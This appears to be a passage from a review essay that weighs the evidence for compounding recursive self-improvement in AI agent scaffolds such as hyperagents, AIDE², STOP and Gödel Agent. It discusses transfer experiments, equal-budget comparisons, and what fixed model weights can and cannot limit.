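The researchers also transferred agents from their hand-customised version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The runs that produced these agents had reached a median of 0.590 on paper review, but the agents gained nothing on mathematics. A high score on the earlier tasks was therefore not enough to make an agent good at improving others.

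Zhang and colleagues credit the difference to the record-keeping tools that hyperagents wrote for themselves. One note from the paper-review runs lists version 55 as the most accurate, at 63%, but too harsh, and version 64 as better balanced. It includes a plan to combine the two. A later note records that the changes in version 65 over-corrected and that version 66 accepted 94% of papers. A meta agent with such notes can avoid repeating a failed edit on any task. This explanation is plausible, and repeating the transfer without the notes would test it.

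The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The initial task agent scored zero on mathematics, as it had on paper review, because its output was in the wrong format. Once a meta agent fixes the format, the score can jump even if the grading itself is no better. The rule for choosing hyperagents may also have contributed to the gain. It would be likely to choose an agent whose reviews were badly formatted but whose descendants soon corrected them, because the improvement would be very large. Correcting the format is also the skill needed to raise the mathematics score above zero.

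The budgets are also equal only in iterations. A meta agent that reads its notes and makes plans may use more model calls per iteration than one given a single-line instruction. Chen and colleagues warn that an equal number of proposals does not guarantee equal compute.

The meta agent did not change during this test. The experiment is therefore evidence that the evolved meta agent is better at improving task agents, but it did not test whether that agent is also better at improving meta agents.

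### The same start after 200 iterations

In a longer experiment on mathematics, Zhang and colleagues let the meta agent edit itself and ran the complete system for 200 iterations, starting from either the transferred hyperagents or the initial one. The system reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) from the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) from the initial one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

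The initial hyperagent nearly caught up with the transferred hyperagents. If transferred improvements made later improvements larger, the gap should have widened, or at least held. The benefit of transfer therefore looks more like a head start than a higher rate of growth. The transferred hyperagents had already scored 0.630 after 50 iterations in the earlier test, so another 150 iterations, with self-editing allowed, seem to have added very little.

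Zhang and colleagues point out that progress becomes harder at higher scores, so a difference of 0.030 may represent more progress near the top of the scale than near the bottom. This could hide a real advantage, but the experiment provides no evidence of one. ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, scored 0.670 on the same test, so neither group had matched a good existing grader.

Each transferred hyperagent took 100 iterations on other tasks to produce, and its head start on mathematics saved at most about 150 iterations. Transfer is worthwhile if people reuse the same hyperagent on many tasks, but the net saving after one use is modest.

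In another run, the researchers combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader as the task agent, which avoids the format problem. After 200 iterations, the test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the whole benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, while the average size of the grading errors hardly changed, from 0.178 to 0.175. This is a useful gain over a strong starting point, but the researchers would need a matching run with the initial meta agent to credit it to the transferred one.

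Zhang and colleagues say that their results suggest improvements can accumulate across runs, but do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### The ignition test

The AIDE² experiments include a test in which the starting program is itself an improver. Srikanth and colleagues argue that recursive self-improvement can accelerate only if a discovered agent is better at running the outer loop than the agent that discovered it. They call this comparison an ignition test.

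The researchers compared AIDE₄₇, the agent accepted at step 47 of the main run, with AIDE_human, the commercial agent that had done all the editing in that run. Each served as the outer-loop agent in three independent runs of 50 steps, trying to improve a copy of AIDE₄₇. The resulting research agents were scored using the usual private grade.

The runs led by AIDE₄₇ ended with a mean grade of 0.780, and those led by AIDE_human with 0.782. The AIDE₄₇ average came near its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE_human. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and do not claim that either agent is better at driving the loop, but they conclude that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse.

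AIDE₄₇ had a higher average than AIDE_human on the held-out machine learning competitions and on the weather task, but it did not get a higher final grade when the task was to improve a research agent. That task is the most relevant test so far of the claim that an improver has become better at improving improvers.

The final grades may have been close to a ceiling. In the main run, AIDE_human had already taken AIDE₄₇ to 0.778 over the remaining steps, which is close to those grades. If most runs level off near 0.78, final grades cannot distinguish a good outer-loop agent from a very good one, and speed is the more useful measure.

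The difference between 20 and 40 steps is interesting for this reason, but it is an average over only three runs. Each curve tracks the highest grade so far, and the grades are noisy, so one lucky rewrite early in one run can change the average a lot. Srikanth and colleagues also did not test the final agents on outside benchmarks, which would have shown whether the gains were real.

Three runs per agent were unlikely to settle the question. Even if all three AIDE₄₇ runs had beaten all three AIDE_human runs, a two-sided rank test would have given p = 0.10, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three are that extreme. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference as large as the typical spread between runs takes about 16 runs per agent. At the main run's pace of 99 rewrites in eight days, the 32 runs for both agents, at 50 steps each, would take roughly 130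 days of running time, though researchers could do several at once.

### Other direct tests

Besides STOP, Chen and colleagues identify three studies that claim a better improver and report a comparison with the same starting program and a matched budget. One of them, MetaRSI, improved one copy of a released system with the original improver and another copy with an updated version. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9, so a is about 1.5 for that starting program. The advantage is substantial, but one comparison does not show whether updating the improver again would bring a further advantage.

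Sivia, like MetaSkill-Evolve, revises skills. Its initial and learned updaters revised the same skill using the same findings, and the learned one did better. MASS compares two generations of a model as the optimiser of a workflow. The later generation did better according to AI judges, but scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. One of the outside judges had also written the practice tasks, so shared preferences could explain part of the gain.

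Feng and colleagues add a fair test of revised instructions to the improvement loop. Their method, HMED, runs paired searches with the old and revised instructions, first from the state in which a problem arose and then from a second state. It keeps the revision if its average advantage is positive.

In one run, HMED compared new instructions with old ones, starting from two states each time. In the first comparison, the new instructions raised a score from 0.80 to 0.84 from the first state, while the old ones gained nothing. Neither gained anything from the second state, and HMED kept the revision. In the next comparison, a further revision raised a score from 0.76 to 0.84 from the first state, while the old instructions again gained nothing. Both reached 0.84 from the second state, but the revised instructions got there one step sooner, and HMED kept this revision too. It rejected the last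 revision, which did better than the old instructions from the first state but worse from the second.

Two successive revisions therefore beat their predecessors from the same starting point, as compounding would require. But the printed scores are all multiples of 0.04, which suggests a test of 25 tasks, so these advantages amount to only one or two tasks. A chance difference of that size could easily decide which instructions HMED keeps.

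In a larger test, Feng and colleagues ran frozen instructions on new ALFWorld tasks. HMED, which chooses revisions by a fair comparison, scored 50.41% with one model and 76.67% with the other. MetaSkill-Evolve, which has no such comparison, scored 49.25% and 76.12%. Choosing revisions this way is sensible, but here it improved the reusable instructions by about one percentage point at most.

To test whether gains grow, researchers would have to repeat the fair test over several generations. They could give improvers from rounds 0, 1, 2 and 3 the same starting improver and budget, then see whether each generation's advantage over the last gets larger. Chen and colleagues list two studies with part of this design. One applied meta agents from rounds 0 to 4 to the same initial task agent, and the other applied code generators from three successive rounds to the same seed model. Later versions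 did better in both, but Chen and colleagues do not record by how much, and neither study reported using equal budgets.

### The case for compounding

Some changes to an improver help with almost any later edit. A record of failed attempts, for example, helps a meta agent whether it is working on a paper reviewer, a mathematics grader or its own code. The transferred hyperagents and MetaRSI both provide evidence that an evolved improver can achieve more from the same starting point. If a change to the improver also helps the program find the next such change, the advantage could compound over generations.

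The experiments may also be too short to detect compounding. With r = 1.2, the first three gains in the toy calculation are 10, 12 and 14.4. A 20% difference between rounds would be hard to see in five runs of STOP or three of AIDE². Scores with a fixed maximum make it even harder, because gains shrink near the maximum however good the improver becomes.

Compounding could also appear as fewer steps per gain instead of larger gains. Suppose the ignition test's 40 and 20 steps reflect a real difference, and each later generation again halves the number of steps needed for a gain of the same size. The generations would then take 40, 20, 10, 5 and so on, and any number of them would fit into 80 steps. Progress would accelerate rapidly, whereas it would level off if the gains halved instead. So far, the evidence for even the first halving is an uncertain average over three runs.

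### The case against

In the two experiments that followed an evolved improver for longest, its advantage in the final score was small or absent. In Hyperagents, the advantage fell from 0.630 after 50 iterations to 0.030 after 200. In AIDE², the discovered agent finished 0.002 behind the human-built one. Both results fit an explanation in which a better improver reaches a good solution sooner, but every improver then runs into the same difficulties.

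Much of the early progress may also come from repairing weak seeds. STOP's seed used only six of the 36 replies it could request, and the initial hyperagent could not correct its output format. An improver can gain a lot by fixing faults like these, but it can fix each one only once. The ignition test avoided this problem by using a strong human-built agent for comparison, and it found no clear advantage.

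Later improvements are also usually harder to find. Srikanth and colleagues cite economic research showing that progress in conventional research and development becomes increasingly costly. In the toy calculation, gains grow only if a exceeds 1/d, so an improver that gets 50% better each round would still produce shrinking gains if d were below about 0.67. MetaRSI's updated improver was about 50% better in one measurement, but nobody has shown that a system can repeat this for many rounds.

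Selective publication may make the evidence look better than it is. Chen and colleagues found 23 improver comparisons among studies claiming a better improver, and 22 favoured the proposed system. In the wider group of 90 studies, 66 ran their improvement loop only once or did not report the number of runs. Researchers are more likely to publish a run that went well, and a single good run cannot show how often the procedure fails.

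## What can improve while the model's weights stay fixed

A model with fixed weights is as capable at the end of a run as at the start. Given the same prompt, it produces each possible reply with the same probability. When scores rise, the code must be sending different prompts, using the replies differently, or getting help from somewhere else.

### Sources of gain

The programmer's original scaffold requests ten faster versions of a sorting function and keeps the best. Suppose a rewritten scaffold produces functions that run twice as fast. The table lists five possible reasons for the speedup and a test for each.

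| Source of gain | What the new scaffold does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| More model calls | Requests thirty versions instead of ten | Let the old scaffold request thirty |
| Better use of the same calls | Requests five, then sends the two fastest back with their timings and requests five more | Give both scaffolds the same budget |
| An outside tool | Runs a profiler, which finds the slowest lines | Give the old scaffold the profiler |
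| A different model | Sends its requests to a stronger model | Run the old scaffold with that model |
| An exact algorithm | Ignores the model and pastes in a standard sorting routine | Block all model calls and see whether the score falls |

Any of these would satisfy someone who only needs to sort lists, but some are more useful than others for different tasks. Thirty requests would help with many kinds of function, at three times the cost. The pasted routine would help only with sorting, much as Gödel Agent's exact search for the Game of 24 solves only that game.

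A fair budget also depends on whether the experimenter counts calls or dollars. A scaffold with longer prompts can cost more than another that makes the same number of calls, and a scaffold with a cheaper model can make more calls for the same money.

The effect of feedback is especially hard to isolate because a model that sees a failed test also gets another attempt. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement research describes one experiment that separates the effect of feedback from those of resampling, format correction and extra computation, and another that compares real feedback with a placebo. The programmer could make a similar comparison by returning some faulty functions with the failed test and others with only a request to try again. If both groups improved equally, seeing the failed test would not have helped.

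Some gains require much more computing. The survey cites a comparison of 34 ways to use more computing on each question. The largest gain over chain of thought was 7.1 points, and it took about 20 times as much computing. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the current progress in self-evolving agents comes from better engineering rather than from recursion.

### Equal budgets and shorter prompts in AIDE²

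AIDE² rules out two of these explanations because it gives every research agent the same dollar budget and the same model for each grading task. An agent can still make more calls if each one costs less.

The final agent, AIDE₈₅, shortens its prompts by replacing the full history in each one with a summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were 7 to about 50 times shorter than those of the initial agent, AIDE₀.

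The saving over a whole run is smaller than these figures suggest. Suppose every program adds 5,000 characters to AIDE₀'s history, and AIDE₈₅'s summary always takes 10,000. At step 100, the prompts have 500,000 and 10,000 characters, a 50-fold difference. Over all 100 steps, AIDE₀ sends about 25 million characters and AIDE₈₅ sends 1 million, a 25-fold difference. The model's replies and running the programs also cost money. If prompts make up half the cost of a run, eliminating them would only double the number of steps possible on the same budget.

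A short prompt is efficient only if it includes what the model needs. AIDE₈₅ also scored higher than AIDE₀ on held-out benchmarks at the same dollar cost, which is evidence of efficiency.

FML-Bench limits each run to 100 steps and sets no dollar limit, so shorter prompts don't allow extra steps. AIDE₈₅ still achieved an average improvement of 19.9%, compared with 15.0% for AIDE₀. Five of AIDE₀'s 54 runs ended early because the prompt became too long for the model, but even if those five had contributed nothing to its average, the other 49 would have averaged only about 16.5%. AIDE₈₅'s steps therefore seem to be more effective as well as cheaper.

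Srikanth and colleagues report that the discovered agents' prompts were also 2.6 to 5.7 times shorter than AIDE_human's on three benchmarks, and 13 to 14 times shorter on the weather task.

On ALE-Bench, the new code raised the score more than a larger budget did. Replacing AIDE₀ with AIDE₈₅ at $5 per run raised the score by 254 points. Increasing AIDE₈₅'s budget to $20 per run, with a longer time limit, added another 68. Extra money may help less once the score is already high, so it would be fairer to compare AIDE₀ at $20 with AIDE₈₅ at $5. To measure the effect of short prompts alone, researchers could add AIDE₈₅'s summaries to AIDE₀ and change nothing else.

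### Calling a stronger model

Yin and colleagues also ran a version of Gödel Agent that was allowed to use stronger models and the internet. The table shows F1 scores for DROP and percentages for everything else.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought with GPT-3.5 | Gödel Agent, restricted | Gödel Agent, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.2 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MGSM | 28.0 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| MMLU | 65.4 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
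| GPQA | 29.2 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the higher scores mainly to the agent's decision to call more powerful models, such as GPT-4o, on some tasks. On MMLU and GPQA, lifting the restrictions added more than three times as many points as the restricted agent had gained over its starting policy.

Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o replaces one set of weights with another, even though nobody has trained a model. A programmer could make the same change by editing one model name in the policy. The jump from 64.2% to 90.6% on MGSM is therefore poor evidence of what new code can do with fixed weights.

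The paper lacks a comparison with GPT-4o using the simple starting policy. If GPT-4o scored about 90% on MGSM with ordinary chain of thought, the agent's scaffold would have added almost nothing. Internet access also makes the result harder to interpret, because the agent might have found useful material, or even benchmark answers, online. The paper does not report separate runs for the two restrictions.

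Even in the restricted runs, a stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote the code and prompts that GPT-3.5 used. In AIDE², Claude Opus 4.7 similarly writes the agents and Gemini 3 Flash runs them. Code from a stronger model can carry some of its knowledge to a weaker one, for example as a hint in a prompt or a well-chosen algorithm. Researchers could measure this effect by having the weaker model do the rewriting too.

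### Weaker and newer models

STOP used the same model for both jobs. Of the three models tested, only GPT-4 raised the average score. Three of GPT-3.5's 25 runs (12%) gained at least 3%, but with so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

GPT-3.5's strategy of replacing strings at random shows how an edit can leave a short program working but break the improver. Suppose each line has a 5% chance of being changed in a way that breaks the program. A ten-line parity solver then has a 60% chance of still working, but a sixty-line improver has only a 5% chance. The meta-utility tests candidates on the short solver, so it can select this strategy before anyone sees its effect on an improver.

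With GPT-4, Zelikman and colleagues saw neither this failure nor runs that stalled because the selected improver returned its input unchanged. Mixtral was poor at improving the parity programs, but its average fell more gradually than GPT-3.5's, partly because its edits to the improver were mostly harmless.

These results depend both on how well a model writes improvers and on how useful its replies are when an improver calls it. Researchers could separate the two abilities by running GPT-4's improvers with GPT-3.5. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that a stronger scaffold and a larger budget might, in principle, overcome some of a weaker model's limitations. The restricted Gödel Agent runs and AIDE² support this, since in each case a cheaper model scored higher with code that a stronger model had written.

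The STOP results are for models from 2023. Zelikman and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to work consistently with any open-source model available at the time. By 2026, MetaSkill-Evolve was running a self-revising loop with Gemma-4 31B, whose weights are public, but that loop revises written instructions rather than an improver's code.

AIDE² provides a better test of whether a finished scaffold works with newer models. The outer loop selected AIDE₈₅ using only Gemini 3 Flash. AIDE₈₅ then beat AIDE₀ with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the weather task, GPT-5.4 on FML-Bench, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on ALE-Bench. The rewrites therefore helped models other than the one used to select them. On MLE-Bench, the two scaffolds nearly tied when run with Claude Fable 5, which suggests that a very capable model may need less help from its scaffold on some tasks.

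AIDE₈₅ with Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher on ALE-Bench than AIDE₀ with Claude Fable 5, but its $20 budget paid for many more calls to the cheaper model, so the result does not mean that Gemini 3 Flash became as capable per call. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a similar result for LEVI, a program-search system whose better search code made up for using smaller models.

None of these AIDE² tests changed the model that proposes the rewrites. To repeat STOP's comparison on newer models, researchers would have to run the whole outer loop once with each model proposing the rewrites.

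### Comparison with expert-built scaffolds

In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those built by experts. Yin and colleagues did not compare Gödel Agent with the most complex agents, such as OpenDevin, and called it unrealistic to expect their system to beat software that had taken people months or years to develop.

By 2026, eight days of computing had produced AIDE₈₅, which matched or beat AIDE_human, the product of two years of development at Weco, on all four held-out benchmarks. The result still depended on earlier human work, because AIDE₀ started with a search design that people had created and AIDE_human proposed every rewrite in the main run.

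AIDE₈₅ only had to score well, while a commercial agent has to stay compatible with existing features and run within the company's systems. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the discovered agents are complex and hard to interpret, which could make them difficult to use in a product.

Experts still seem to write better skill files for agents than language models do. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, human-written skills raised pass rates on SkillsBench by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. Several newer systems try to close this gap by testing and revising the skills, which is closer to how AIDE² improves its agents.

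### Do fixed weights limit the process?

Fixed weights limit how likely a single model call is to produce a particular good program. Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing that program in reply to some prompt. A scaffold that sends the prompt about 700 times has a 50% chance of getting the program. If the chance per call is one in a billion, the scaffold needs about 700 million calls for the same odds. A rewritten scaffold can raise the chance per call by using a better prompt, but the weights determine the chance for every possible prompt, so no rewrite can raise it above the chance for the best one.

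Yin and colleagues also warn that an agent's code becomes more complex as the agent rewrites itself, and that understanding this code may require exponentially more intelligence. A fixed model could eventually become unable to improve the program it has built. Nobody has measured how complex the code would have to be for this to happen.

Many calls to a fixed model can achieve things that one call cannot. Zelikman and colleagues state this precisely for output length. Suppose a model can return at most c characters per call. The seed improver returns a single reply, so it can't produce a program longer than c characters. Another improver can request one part of the program at a time and join the parts. With c = 4,000 and six calls, it can produce a program of 24,000 characters.

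If a run lasts b steps, and each model call takes k steps and returns at most c characters, the run can make at most b/k calls in sequence and get up to cb/k characters from the model. Ordinary code in the scaffold can generate still more text. A longer program is not necessarily better, because its parts have to work together and the model's input can include only some of them when it makes a repair.

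The survey by Chen and colleagues also cites a formal result showing that, under certain assumptions, a system that makes a finite number of internal changes stays within its current class of computation. This limit is weak in practice because a language such as Python can already express any program that an ordinary computer can run, so a self-written scaffold could become far better without leaving that class. The harder problem is finding the better program and recognising it with reasonable resources.

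Recognising a better program usually takes information from outside the model. The programmer's timer, for example, shows that a function took eight seconds, which the model's weights do not contain. The survey cites earlier work showing that, without such feedback, language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning and may make their answers worse. A loop with fixed weights is therefore likely to improve sorting functions more than research papers, which are much harder to test.

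Researchers disagree about whether to call this recursive self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement because the model itself does not change, which they describe as a fundamental limitation. They also report that a model can improve the code that calls it without any change to its weights. Srikanth and colleagues use the term for AIDE², but specify that the improvement is in the code around the model.

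Training the model would remove the limit on what a single call can do. Ren and colleagues describe this route as slower but more stable, with gains that carry over to many tasks. It could also reduce the cost of each call, because a trained model can use a lesson that a scaffold would have to include in every prompt.

Zelikman and colleagues expected that commercial training services could let self-improving programs update the model's weights too. A-Evolve-Training, a system described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, has since done something similar. Over several weeks and without human involvement, it ran four rounds of further training on a 30-billion-parameter model. It chose the changes to the data and training method, launched the runs and decided which results to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87.
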